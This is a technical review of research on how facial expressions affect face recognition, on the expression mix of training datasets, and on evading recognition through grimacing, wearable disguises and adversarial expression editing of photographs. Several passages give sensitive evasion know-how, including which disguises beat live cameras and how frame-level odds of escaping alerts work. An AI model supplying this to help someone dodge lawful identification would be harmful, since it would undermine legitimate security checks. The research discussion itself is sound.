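The reviewers cite the paper by Peña and colleagues for the claim that sadness harms recognition, but the paper does not support it. Sadness was close to neutral on all three models, at 0.73, 0.52 and 0.53, and the text groups it with happiness and surprise as the expressions with the lowest scores. These scores are distances, so lower is better. If the reviewers had mistaken them for similarities, they would also have listed happiness and surprise as harmful, but they get those two right. The simplest explanation is that they wrote "sadness" where the source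 has "anger". A few pages later, they even write that moderate sadness usually differs only slightly from a neutral expression.

The slip could matter because Merkle and colleagues suggest that a quality check might weight each expression by its effect on recognition. A check with weights based on their summary would penalise sad faces and could accept angry ones.

They also cite the experiment as empirical confirmation that using only neutral pictures improves recognition. It offers some indirect support for this, but no direct confirmation, because it contains no genuine pair of two neutral pictures. In the strongest model, neutral has the lowest average distance to the six other expressions, at 0.57. Disgust has the highest, at 0.66, followed by happiness at 0.64. A smiling enrolled photograph matched a neutral face well but matched nearly every other expression poorly.

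The mismatch between two expressions can matter more than how far either is from neutral. For example, an angry face was closer to the same person's sad face (0.55) than to their neutral one (0.59).

### Why smiling faces can score better

In *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2021) found that smiling helped recognition, which appears to contradict all this. They used 3.3 million web photographs of more than 9,000 people, labelled for 47 attributes such as hair colour, glasses and smiling. For each attribute, they calculated separate error rates for pictures with and without it.

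With ArcFace and a false match rate of 0.1%, the system missed 5.93% of genuine pairs among smiling pictures and 9.65% among pictures without a smile. At a false match rate of 0.01%, it missed 8.48% and 14.57%. FaceNet made far more errors, but it also missed fewer pairs among smiling pictures (34.06% against 47.88% at the 0.1% rate). To check whether the groups' unequal sizes had caused the difference, the researchers drew random sets of pictures of the same sizes as the groups. These sets had nearly equal error rates.

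With ArcFace, the researchers also found fewer errors for closed mouths (5.40%) than for open ones (7.79%). But the random sets differed by 13%, more than the 10% they allowed, so the result is not valid by their own rule. The corresponding FaceNet result passed the check.

These figures do not measure the effect of a change of expression. In the smiling group, smiles are compared with smiles, so the two pictures in a genuine pair share an expression, whereas Peña and colleagues always compared two different ones. The group without smiles mixes neutral faces with angry, shouting and puzzled ones, so its genuine pairs can differ more. Smiling pictures may also be better because they were taken when someone was facing a photographer in good light. Terhörst and colleagues consider that kind of explanation for another of their findings, that people wearing neckties are easier to recognise.

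One study reports that expressions other than neutral reduce recognition performance, but its only expression labels are smiling and a closed mouth. It did not measure the effects of disgust, anger or fear.

Across these studies, disgust seems to harm recognition the most of the six basic expressions, followed by anger, though the evidence for that order comes mainly from one experiment with three models. A scream, which a study limited to those six would miss, did more harm. Idiap-ResNet-50 rejected about 1% of genuine pairs because of disgust and 12.3% because of a scream.

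### Newer models and mixed conditions

The models in the CFEE experiment are now old, and no published study appears to repeat its design on models from 2025 or 2026, whether with posed, spontaneous or extreme expressions. The nearest recent work, *OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses computer-edited faces. It used a generative model to add changes such as smiles and frowns, at five strengths, to photographs from three standard test sets. It tested 19 open models and three commercial services on these images and on many other kinds of alteration.

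An editing program may slightly alter the identity while changing the mouth, although Kang and colleagues judged their edits close to real effects. They tested changes in age, head pose and accessories as well as expression, and overall, models that did better on the original photographs tended to be more robust to the changes. The gap between VGG16 and LResNet100E-IR fits this pattern.

Even strong models may be less accurate when a change of expression coincides with another change. Peña and colleagues expected expression to have a larger effect once lighting, pose and other conditions varied too, but they could not test this with their laboratory photographs. *Investigation into the reliability of facial recognition systems* (2020) tested expression combined with make-up. It reports equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are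 equally common. The rate was below 1% for varied expressions alone and for make-up alone, but 4.68% for full make-up and varied expressions together.

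## How much of the problem comes from the training data

Peña and colleagues suspect that recognition models struggle with disgust and anger because few training photographs show either expression. The explanation is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the effect, and some of their own results count against its simplest version.

### Six databases, mostly neutral and smiling

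To measure which expressions face databases contain, the researchers ran Affectiva, a commercial program that labels facial expressions, on six widely used collections.

| Database | Images | Neutral | Happy | Surprised | Disgusted | Angry | Sad | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | 8.5 million | 83.7% | 5.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 0.2% | about 0% |
| MegaFace | 4.7 million | 82.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 0.1% | about 0% |
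| VGGFace2 | 3.3 million | 64.5% | 28.2% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| CelebA | 203,000 | 62.2% | 33.3% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| IJB-C | 21,000 | 66.2% | 26.9% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 13,000 | 61.2% | 28.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Neutral and happy faces together make up from 86.5% (MegaFace) to 95.5% (CelebA) of the images. Sadness never exceeds 0.3%, and fear never exceeds 0.1%. The paper says that happiness is the second most common expression in every dataset, but in MegaFace both anger and disgust are more common than happiness.

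These proportions reflect how researchers collect faces. They usually search the web for the names of well-known people and download the results. Celebrities at premieres and press events tend to smile or keep a composed face, and whoever publishes the pictures tends to choose flattering ones. *DigiFace-1M* (Bae, Hewitt and colleagues, 2022) notes that such photographs also overrepresent strong lighting and make-up. Fame is only part of the explanation, though, because 82% of the faces in MegaFace are neutral, and its photographs were posted on Flickr by members of the public.

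Even collections built to study emotion have the same gap. In the training images of *AffectNet+* (2024), a web collection for expression-recognition software, about 47% of faces are happy and 1.3% are disgusted. Automatically collected datasets lean towards happy and neutral faces because these are more common online and easier to tell apart from other expressions, according to *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025). The second reason concerns labelling, which could also have distorted the figures in the table.

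### How far to trust the labels

Peña and colleagues say Affectiva is reliable, citing an earlier comparison with electrical recordings of facial muscles. They do not report hand-checking any of the labels it gave the web photographs.

Labelling errors distort the figures for rare expressions most. Suppose a database of 100,000 photographs contains 80,000 neutral faces and 500 disgusted ones. If a program recognises 70% of the disgusted faces (350) and mislabels only 2% of the neutral faces as disgusted (1,600), it would report 1,950 disgusted faces. That is almost four times the true number, and fewer than one in five would be correctly labelled. Errors can also hide an expression, so that fear would almost disappear from the table if the program labelled most fearful faces as surprised.

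The table's figures for happy faces may be unreliable. MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2 both consist largely of pictures of public figures found through search engines, yet the share of happy faces is 5.7% in one and 28.2% in the other. It seems unlikely that people in one collection really smile five times as often. Affectiva may have missed smiles in small or tightly cropped pictures and labelled those faces neutral, but nobody appears to have tested this.

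Expression labels also vary from one dataset to another. In *A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias*, Li and Deng (2019) trained classifiers on each of seven expression datasets. On average, the classifiers chose the correct expression out of seven for 63.8% of new images from the dataset they were trained on, but for 39.4% of images from the other datasets. They attribute the drop partly to differences in cameras and settings, and partly to annotators who disagree about what each expression looks like.

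The errors can also vary with the perceived race of the person pictured. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) tested two expression classifiers on photographs labelled by perceived race. Among faces classified as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, 23.4% of those perceived as white were smiling, compared with 33% of those perceived as Black and 37.7% of those perceived as Southeast Asian. Another 32.7% of the white group and 51.2% of the Black group had neutral expressions.

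Affectiva was not one of the two classifiers. If it makes similar mistakes, some of the "angry" and "disgusted" faces in the table are actually smiling or neutral, and these are disproportionately faces of people who are not white. The training data would then contain even fewer angry and disgusted faces than the table shows.

The broad finding that most faces in the data are neutral or smiling still holds. But the differences between the rare expressions, such as 2.0% for disgust and 0.2% for sadness, are much less certain.

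### The coverage argument

The explanation based on training data has four steps:

1. Some expressions appear in few training images.
2. As a result, few people in the training set have both a picture with a rare expression and a picture with a common one.
3. Without such same-person pairs, the network does not learn to ignore the rare expression.
4. When a new person makes that expression, their embedding therefore lands further from their enrolled image.

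The table supports the first step. The second depends on how many pictures there are of each person, as well as on how rare the expression is. Bae and colleagues describe MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, as having 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, or about 68 each. If 4.6% of the images show disgust and they are spread at random, the chance that a person has at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.046)^68 ≈ 96%

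Sadness appears in only 0.2% of images, but a person still has about a 13% chance of having at least one sad image, which amounts to some 11,000 people. The true numbers are probably lower because real expressions are clustered. An actor who plays villains, for example, may account for dozens of scowls. Even so, an expression found in a small share of images can appear at least once for many people.

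The third step is the least certain. The training loss does not directly teach a network to discount an expression that never appears in the data. But the muscle movements that make up an expression also occur in other situations. People narrow their eyes in sunlight and raise their upper lip when they laugh or talk. A network that learns to discount these movements may be able to identify people who look disgusted, even if it never trained on a disgusted face. Leroy and colleagues found some transfer of this kind in their fine-tuning experiments, where varying one attribute also raised tolerance of others.

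The fourth step leaves out how much an expression changes the face. A sad face may stay close to a neutral one because the two look similar, even if the training set contains few sad faces.

### Does the argument fit the results?

The rarity of an expression in the training data does not fully explain how much it disrupted recognition in the experiment by Peña and colleagues. Rarity alone would make fear and sadness the most disruptive expressions and happiness the least. Instead, disgust moved faces furthest from neutral in all three models and sadness was among the least disruptive expressions, although Affectiva detected 10 times as many disgusted faces as sad ones in VGGFace2 and 23 times as many in MS-Celeb-1M.

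The rank correlation between an expression's rarity in a model's training database and its distance from neutral is about 0.46 for ResNet-50, 0.12 for VGG16 and −0.31 for LResNet100E-IR. A value of 1 would mean that rarer expressions always lay further from neutral, 0 that there was no relation, and −1 that the order was reversed. With only six expressions, chance could easily produce any of these values, so the results give little support to a link between rarity and harm, but they don't refute it.

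The training data may still explain part of the problem, since an expression's rarity and how much it deforms the face may both matter. On this view, disgust does so much harm because it is uncommon and changes the face a great deal, while sadness does less because it is rare but subtle. The disgusted faces on the web may also be milder than the ones volunteers posed in the laboratory, or may not be disgusted at all.

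The best evidence that training data contributes to the problem comes from smiles, which affected all three models less than disgust did, even though the two expressions deform the face about equally. Peña and colleagues also found that genuine scores clustered more tightly for happy faces than for other expressions. We would expect both results if the models had been trained on hundreds of thousands of smiles, although smiles may also be easier to recognise through for some other reason.

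Differences between the models are harder to attribute to the data. VGG16 and ResNet-50 both learned from VGGFace2, so their training data had the same share of each expression. Yet ResNet-50 matched disgusted faces to neutral ones far more reliably. Something other than expression coverage must explain most of that gap, unless VGG16 needs many more examples to learn to match faces across expressions equally well.

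The strongest model, LResNet100E-IR, is even more awkward for an argument based on shares, because it learned from a version of MS-Celeb-1M, the most heavily neutral of the six databases. But a small share of a very large database can still be a large number of images. Multiplying the shares by the database sizes gives these rough counts:

| Expression | MS-Celeb-1M | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 485,000 | 931,000 |
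| Surprised | 187,000 | 109,000 |
| Disgusted | 391,000 | 66,000 |
| Angry | 289,000 | 13,000 |
| Sad | 17,000 | 6,600 |

MS-Celeb-1M has about 22 times as many angry faces as VGGFace2. The model's developers used a cleaned version, which would still contain about 15 times as many if it has 5.8 million images and the same proportions. Judged by counts instead of shares, the strongest model had better coverage of every expression in the table except happiness, so its robustness is compatible with the coverage argument.

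Several other explanations fit the result equally well. Besides its different design and loss, LResNet100E-IR had cleaner labels, many more people in its training data and a different face detector. Any of these could have made it more robust to expressions, and three models are far too few to separate their effects.

### What would settle it

To establish the cause, researchers would need to train the same network several times, changing only which expressions appear in the training pictures. Each training set should have the same people, the same number of pictures per person, and similar lighting and head angles. One set could contain only neutral and smiling faces. A second could replace, say, three of each person's neutral pictures with disgusted ones. A third could contain as many disgusted pictures as the second, but only of people who show no other expression. Comparing the second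 and third would show whether it matters that the same person appears with different expressions, or only how many disgusted pictures there are.

The researchers would then compare false non-matches for disgusted faces at a fixed false match rate. If the coverage argument is right, these errors should fall in the second version, while errors on unrelated conditions, such as a large age gap, should stay about the same. Repeating each training run with different random starting points would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

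Similar experiments exist for head angle. *Empirically Analyzing the Effect of Dataset Biases on Deep Face Recognition Systems* (2017) used a 3D face model to build synthetic training sets with deliberate biases. Bae and colleagues later compared two training sets, each with 18 computer-rendered images of each of 10,000 invented people. One set used randomly selected views, and the other used the views closest to straight ahead. Accuracy on a test that compares frontal and profile photographs was 82.0% with random views and 67.2% with near-frontal views. On a test with large age gaps, it was almost the same, at 76.4% and 76.8%. The wider range of head angles therefore greatly improved matching across angles but not across ages. Bae and colleagues ran similar comparisons for accessories and skin textures, but not for expression.

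Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test for expression in *SynFace*. They used an image generator with separate controls for identity, expression, head angle and lighting to make several training sets, each with 5,000 invented people and 50 images per person. A network trained on images where only identity varied scored 74.55% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where guessing would score 50%. When expression varied as well, the score was 73.72%. Varying the head angle or the lighting instead produced much higher accuracy.

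This result is weak evidence that expression coverage is useless, because the test could hardly have detected a benefit. The generator produced mostly smiles, so, as Qiu and colleagues point out, the network effectively had only about one distinct picture of each person in either set. The gap of 0.83 percentage points is about 50 of the 6,000 test pairs, and a second training run might reverse it. Affectiva classified about 89% of the test photographs as neutral or happy, so even a network that handled disgust perfectly would have gained little.

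*MorphGAN* (2020) examined the question by changing the expression in test images. The researchers fine-tuned a recognition network on two video frames of each of 150 people, then tested it on generated faces whose expressions differed increasingly from the original. Accuracy generally fell as the difference grew, and they suggested that limited training data was the cause. But changes that altered the picture less, such as raising or lowering the eyebrows, also reduced accuracy less, as we would expect if the size of the deformation were the main factor. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the researchers did not vary the training data.

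### Showing the rare images more often

The easiest remedy is to use rare images more often during training. Amigo Galán, Rivas Perea and Marks (2023) tried this in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias on Facial Expression Recognition*, in response to the findings of Peña and colleagues. Their system learns a compressed description of each image, uses it to estimate how rare the image is, and selects rarer images more often. Nobody has to identify the rare expressions in advance.

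Accuracy rose from 21.5% to 34.1% for disgust and from 17.0% to 24.5% for fear. It fell from 40.7% to 33.9% for neutral faces and from 74.9% to about 67% for happy ones. Average accuracy across the eight expressions rose from 35.6% to 38.0%, but accuracy across all images fell from 47.8% to 46.7%.

These networks classified expressions rather than identifying people, so the experiment does not show that rebalancing helps face recognition. If the same trade-off applied there, an operator might object to losing accuracy on neutral faces, which make up most enrolled images, to handle an occasional grimace better. And if a training set has no disgusted picture of someone, rebalancing it by repeating other people's disgusted pictures adds no example of how that person's face changes.

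### Editing new expressions onto real people

Synthetic images could supply the missing pairs, and Peña and colleagues recommend trying them. An earlier paper, *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces* (2016), added computer-made versions of real people's photographs to CASIA-WebFace, a training set of about 490,000 images. The new versions had different head angles and underlying face shapes, but the only new expression was a closed mouth. That gives a person who always smiles a second expression, but it adds no disgust, anger or fear.

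More recent software can edit single muscle movements. To train software that detects action units, *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) turned each neutral face in its training data into 12 versions, each with a different action unit. The 12 include the wrinkled nose (9) but not the raised upper lip (10), so the method would need at least one more action unit, and the ability to combine two, to produce a typical disgusted face.

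Adding edited or generated pictures of real people can help recognition in other ways. *ID-Booth* (2025) started with a small laboratory collection and generated 21 new pictures of each consenting participant in more natural settings. Average accuracy improved by 6.1%, from a level not far above guessing. In *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026), a network for blurry surveillance images did best, at 61.5%, after fine-tuning on a mixture of real pictures and copies with added masks and sunglasses. Neither experiment isolated expression, though the second could be a model for one that does.

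Editing the expression in a face image is useful only if the image still shows the same person. *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (2021) compared a synthetic version of Multi-PIE, the laboratory collection of varied expressions, with the original. Two recognition networks did markedly worse on the synthetic expressions than on the real ones. One possible reason is that the generator altered features that a real expression does not change. A network trained on images with this flaw would learn to ignore differences that it needs to tell people apart.

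### Training on people who do not exist

Entirely synthetic datasets avoid the need to collect photographs of real people looking disgusted, and they have improved quickly. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) lists four recent generators whose images can train networks as accurate as those trained on real faces, or in some cases more accurate. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is varying each invented person's appearance without making different people look too alike.

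Mi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion*, measured this trade-off. Their generator, MorphFace, takes an identity and 236 numbers that describe a picture's style, 50 of which set the expression. The others control face shape, head angle, skin texture and lighting. They compared four ways of choosing the style:

| Choice of style | Variety score | Average similarity within a person | Recognition accuracy |
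|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from one reference picture | 0.178 | 0.61 | 82.6% |
| Left uncontrolled | 0.475 | 0.41 | 91.6% |
| Drawn from one range for everyone | 0.720 | 0.33 | 92.4% |
| Drawn from a separate range for each person | 0.642 | 0.45 | 93.3% |

The network learned little from almost identical pictures, but the most varied set did not give the best results either, because its pictures of one person had begun to look like different people. All five kinds of style varied together, so the effect of expression cannot be separated out from the table. Mi and colleagues also drew their styles from the distribution in CASIA-WebFace, which consists of web photographs. A generator that closely imitates them will presumably produce few disgusted faces too.

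Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, found that DigiFace-1M, the set of rendered faces that Bae and colleagues released, represented the full range of expressions better than four other synthetic datasets and CASIA-WebFace. Yet networks trained on DigiFace-1M were about 11 percentage points less accurate on standard tests than those trained on CASIA-WebFace. The varied expressions did not necessarily cause this gap, because the rendered faces also look less realistic and the invented people are less distinct from one another. None of the tests focused on expression.

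Wu and colleagues concluded that many generators fail to keep an invented person recognisable from picture to picture. They filtered most images in their own dataset with an existing recognition model, requiring a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the person's main picture. This removes images that look like a different person, but it could also remove the expressions that recognition models handle worst. If a generator produced a convincing disgusted face that the existing model failed to match, the filter would discard the kind of image most useful for training the next model.

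Synthetic identities have other drawbacks. Of the 11 synthetic datasets that Wu and colleagues tested on identical twins, only one produced a network that did slightly better than guessing, at 50.15%. A network trained on CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real faces, reached 54.17%. The networks trained on synthetic faces also showed larger accuracy gaps between demographic groups.

### The limits of posed expressions

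Laboratory collections could supply real disgusted faces with reliable labels, but they contain few people. CFEE has 230 participants and DISFA, the collection used for the action-unit edits, has 32, while a large training set has tens of thousands. Most expressions in laboratory collections are also posed on request.

Web collections contain many posed expressions too. Khan and Stinson examined 761 images from AffectNet and RAF-DB, two datasets meant to show natural expressions, and judged 46.5% of the AffectNet images and 35.3% of the RAF-DB images to be posed. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks were not raised. For other expressions, they looked for signs such as a recognisable film actor, a plain studio background, or a direct gaze under artificial lighting. Because these rules are rough, the percentages are rough estimates.

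A posed smile can use different muscles from a spontaneous one, and the same may be true of other expressions. A network trained on posed disgust could therefore do well on a laboratory test, where the disgust is also posed, without getting much better at recognizing spontaneous disgust. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* identified only four datasets with spontaneous expressions, all made by filming people as they watched videos. Expression-recognition software did poorly on these datasets.

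Posed pictures are more relevant to deliberate evasion, since an evader is also posing. But evaders can make any face they like. A network trained on posed disgust might recognize people making that expression and still fail when they puff their cheeks and shut one eye.

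## People making faces at cameras to avoid recognition

Someone who wants to evade recognition can try many facial expressions and keep the one that works best. Damer, Wainakh and colleagues (2018) studied this kind of evasion in *CrazyFaces*, focusing on systems that check faces against a watchlist.

One paper's abstract is a short story about a wanted man who sees that his favourite band is playing in a nearby town. He can get there only by train, and the station has a new face identification system. He remembers that the police once photographed him against a white background, and wonders whether pulling a "crazy-face" would stop the cameras from identifying him. He asks a friend to build a recognition program from open-source parts, then practises making faces at it to find one that it won't identify as his. The abstract ends as he sets off for the station, unsure whether the trick will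 work.

The man in the story knows roughly what his enrolled image looks like, and he can test each grimace against a working program. He uses no mask or make-up, so a check for them would find nothing. But he cannot access the station's own system or see its scores or threshold.

Merkle and colleagues cite the study as showing that people can prevent state-of-the-art systems from recognising them by grimacing. They add that such systems cope well with slight changes of expression. Their summary gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how often grimacing works. The systems were state of the art in 2018, and in later experiments with posed expressions, strong models made far fewer errors than weak ones.

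### Practising on one system and facing another

An expression that defeats the face recognition program a person practices with may not work on the system at a station. *Advanced analyses of CrazyFaces attacks on face identification systems*, a 2020 bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, illustrates this problem with a sequel to the story. In the sequel, a criminal who has repeatedly escaped surveillance cameras by changing his expression is caught at a bank because it uses a different recognition system. After five years in prison, he wonders whether any expression would defeat most systems.

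The arrest is fictional, but de Freitas Pereira and colleagues found in tests with screaming faces that real systems respond very differently to the same change in a face.

Face masks produced an even larger difference between systems. For *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance*, Damer, Grebe and colleagues (2020) filmed 24 people with and without masks and compared the masked faces with unmasked enrolled images. At a false match rate of at most 0.1%, SphereFace, an academic model, missed 50% of genuine pairs, while ArcFace missed 5.2% and a commercial system 0.3%. These figures exclude the 3–5% of masked images from which the software could not extract an embedding. Someone who tested a mask on SphereFace would have greatly overestimated how well it worked against the commercial system.

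Choosing the best of many attempts adds to the problem. Suppose someone tries 50 grimaces at home and keeps the one with the lowest similarity score. Part of the reduction may come from a change that would affect any system, but part will come from quirks of the practice program, the lighting or the exact moment of capture. Picking the lowest score favours grimaces whose scores were lowered by those quirks, so the chosen face will probably score higher at the station than it did at home.

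"Are You You?", a project by the Dutch artist and technology critic Tijmen Schep, invites visitors to escape face recognition by making faces. It demonstrates that a recognition result can depend on expression, but it doesn't measure how often grimacing works in general. Visitors choose to take part, and those who succeed may be more likely to talk about it. A police or border system might also respond differently to the same face.

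### Disguises on people walking past a camera

Petrelli and colleagues tested physical disguises on people walking towards live cameras, which makes their study a useful comparison. Six product designers came up with 120 ideas for avoiding recognition in two hours. The researchers merged similar ideas, kept 50, and tested mock-ups on themselves in spring 2021. They counted a disguise as successful only if it defeated every combination of camera and recognition model they tried, and 19 did.

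None of the ideas described in the paper relies on expression, probably because the researchers asked the designers for something a person could wear. The study therefore doesn't show whether a grimace works better or worse than a disguise. However, one result suggests that a grimace would have worked poorly in those early tests. Every successful disguise hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, while masks and false features that left them visible failed. An expression can narrow the eyes and wrinkle the nose, but it leaves both in view.

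From the 19 successes, the researchers developed seven disguises. Three were patterned snoods, tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face. Another was a pair of dusty safety goggles, an idea from a researcher whose phone would not unlock while they were wearing some. The other three were a pair of glasses and two hats, all fitted with lights. The researchers simplified several designs to make them safe and comfortable, and later concluded that the changes had made them much less effective.

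Fourteen people then wore the disguises through a hall, along a corridor and up to a camera at face height, as at a passport gate. At the gate, both recognition models identified everyone who wore no disguise. The cameras in the hall and corridor were high up, and the corridor was unevenly lit. In those two places, only one model identified more than 70% of undisguised people. Someone who grimaced in that hall and went unrecognised might also have gone unrecognised with a relaxed face. To measure the effect of a grimace, researchers would need to film the same person walking the same route with and without one.

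The final experiment used only the gate, where recognition worked best. In 2023, 39 people walked up to the camera, first undisguised and then in each of the seven disguises. The researchers compared the recordings with one good photograph of each participant, using 54 combinations of face detector, recognition model and distance measure. In January 2024, they ran three newer models on the same recordings, so any improvement came from the software and not from changes in behaviour or lighting.

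The table gives the share of the 22 white participants (slightly fewer in some conditions) whom the software identified. The first two results columns use whichever combination did best for each disguise. The last two use a single combination built around QMagFace, one of the newer models, first with the 39 participants in the database and then with 3,000 other people added.

| Disguise | Best in 2023 | Best in 2024 | QMagFace, 39 people | QMagFace, 3,000 added |
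|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Glasses, lights on | 59% | 73% | 55% | 57% |
| Hat with white light | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |
| Hat with coloured light | 68% | 76% | 57% | 65% |

The newer models were much better at identifying people in snoods. The best result for the snood with lines rose from 18% to 76%. But an operator can't switch to the best combination for each disguise, so the QMagFace columns are more realistic.

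Much of the improvement also depended on having a small database. With 3,000 more people in the database, QMagFace's result for the snood with lines fell from 62% to 20%, while its result for uncovered faces fell only from 100% to 95%. Petrelli and colleagues suggest that a few visible features are enough to tell people apart in a small group but not in a larger one. The same could be true of distorted faces, which they did not test.

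Results for the other participants were less precise because the researchers tested only nine brown and eight black people, so one person changes those results by 11 to 13 percentage points. The goggles were effective in all three groups. With the larger database, QMagFace identified 24% of white, 11% of brown and 12% of black participants who wore them.

The researchers used open-source software for these experiments to keep the recordings private. They also cite a 2022 test on London streets in which a commercial system correctly identified 89% of a controlled group. Even a strong commercial system can therefore miss some people in good daylight, and a study of grimacing should count only the misses beyond that baseline.

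### One walk, many frames

A walk past a camera produces many frames, and the system may need only one good one. Suppose a grimace gives someone a 90% chance of being missed in each frame, and the system raises an alert if any frame matches. If the results in different frames are independent, the chance of being missed in all 20 frames is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. A face that works nine times out of ten in still photographs would fail about seven times out of eight on video. The 90% is an invented figure, not a measurement of any grimace.

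The result also depends on how the system combines frames. Comparing each passer-by 20 times creates 20 chances of a false alert. If the chance is one in 100,000 per frame, it becomes about one in 5,000 per person, which could be too high at a busy station. The operator might therefore require three matching frames before the system raises an alert. The grimacing person then escapes if zero, one or two frames match:

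0.122 + 0.270 + 0.285 ≈ 0.68

Their chance of escaping rises from 12% to 68%, with the same face and the same recognition model.

An error rate per frame can make a system look much worse than it is over a whole walk. Petrelli and colleagues assigned each recording by majority vote to the person the software identified in the most frames. For white participants without a disguise, the best combination in 2023 detected 391 faces in 22 recordings, or about 18 per walk. It matched only 62% of those faces to the right person, yet the vote identified all 22 people correctly. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) reports a live test with two cameras in which the system identified people without make-up in only 47.57% of frames.

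However, frames from one walk are not independent. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same face, from the same angle and in the same light, so if one fails to match, the other probably will too. Suppose the 20 frames fall into four runs of five, and the frames in each run always succeed or fail together. The system then has four independent chances, so the person escapes with probability 0.9^4, or about 66%. If all 20 frames succeed or fail together, the probability of escape is 90%.

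Differences between people have a similar effect. Suppose half of those who grimace have a 99% chance of being missed in each frame, while the other half have an 81% chance. The average is still 90%, but the chance of being missed in all 20 frames is

½ × 0.99^20 + ½ × 0.81^20 ≈ ½ × 0.818 + ½ × 0.015 ≈ 0.42

Overall, 42% would escape instead of 12%. Almost all of them would come from the first group, whose members each have an 82% chance of escaping. Real people differ in this way. Petrelli and colleagues found that one white man was eight times harder to identify than the easiest white participant, even with no disguise. He had paused in front of the camera for a few seconds, and the researchers found no obvious explanation in his behaviour.

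The researchers also increased the number of frames they analysed from two per second to five and then ten, and found no statistically significant change in performance, as we would expect if neighbouring frames add little new information. But the test used a majority vote, so it doesn't show what would happen in a system that raises an alert after a single match.

### Holding an expression while people watch

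The calculation assumes that the person holds the grimace for the whole walk. But the person may talk, swallow or relax for a moment, and each lapse gives the camera a chance to capture a more ordinary face. Holding a strong expression also takes continuous muscular effort, unlike wearing a mask, which covers the same part of the face in every frame. None of the studies discussed here reports how long people can keep up a grimace that defeats recognition.

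The person also has to know when a camera is filming. *Watchlist Challenge* (2024) tested how well software can find 1,000 known people in surveillance images, and the people filmed were typically unaware of the camera. The images show whatever expressions people happened to have, so they are useful for measuring ordinary errors but not the effect of deliberate grimacing.

Other conditions may help someone evade recognition whatever their expression. NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, published in 2017, lists motion blur, people blocking the view and low resolution among the reasons recognition is harder in video than in still photographs. These problems can affect many frames in a row, which makes the frames less independent, and they make it harder to tell whether a grimace caused a miss.

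A contorted face can also attract attention from people nearby. Petrelli and colleagues wanted disguises that would pass unnoticed in the street, and some could be switched on and off. A brief grimace might look like a yawn or a reaction to bright light, but someone who holds an extreme one while crossing a station is likely to look odd. At a staffed border gate, an officer can ask the traveller to relax their face and try again.

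Disguису can fool human observers too. In *Deliberate Disguise*, Noyes and Jenkins found that people could avoid being recognised more easily than they could impersonate someone else. Disguises were less effective against observers who knew the person, although evasion made even those observers less accurate. An officer who knows a wanted person well may therefore recognise them when a stranger with a photograph would not.

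In a live watchlist search, though, human reviewers usually see only the faces the software flags. They can reject a false match, but if a grimace prevents an alert, they have nothing to review.

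## Photographs edited so that a new expression hides the identity

People who post portraits online can use software to change their expression after the photograph is taken, instead of grimacing for the camera. The software can also alter the face so that a recognition model links the picture to somebody else, while friends still see the same person with, for example, a surprised look. It can calculate which alterations mislead a recognition model, which a person making faces at a camera cannot do.

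### Why an expression makes good cover

The oldest way to mislead a face recognition model with a computed change is to add noise to the pixels, but noise strong enough to work often leaves a visible texture. Later tools hid the change in digital lipstick and eye shadow. Le and Woo (2026), in *Machine Pareidolia*, argue that make-up looks unnatural on many men and people with darker skin, and that transferring it can change the skin tone. Almost any face can look surprised, and editing the expression mostly changes the area around the brows, eyes and mouth.

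Le and Woo also compared how make-up and expression edits change an image. Make-up mostly altered low frequencies, which are gradual changes such as the shading of a cheek. Expression edits mostly altered medium and high frequencies, which include edges and creases. Le and Woo argue that computed changes blend in better at those frequencies.

A visible change may bother people less than a faint one with no obvious purpose. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) introduced protective versions of Instagram-style filters and tested how acceptable 630 people found them. A black-and-white filter changed the pictures most, yet people rated it the most acceptable of the protected versions. LowKey, an older tool that adds faint noise, changed them least but was rated among the least acceptable. These filters were applied to strangers' photographs, though, and people may be fussier about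 a new expression on their own face, because it changes what they appear to feel.

### How MAP edits a photograph

Le and Woo's method is called Machine Pareidolia (MAP). Pareidolia is the tendency to see faces in objects such as toast. The method involves the original picture x_o, the edited version x_p, and a photograph x_t of the target, another person whom the edited face should match.

MAP edits the photograph with a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy images into clean ones. It adds some random noise to x_o, and the network removes the noise step by step. Normally this would return roughly the same photograph. Le and Woo adjust the network's weights so that the returned face has a new expression and an embedding close to the target's. They trained it on 200 images from each of two datasets.

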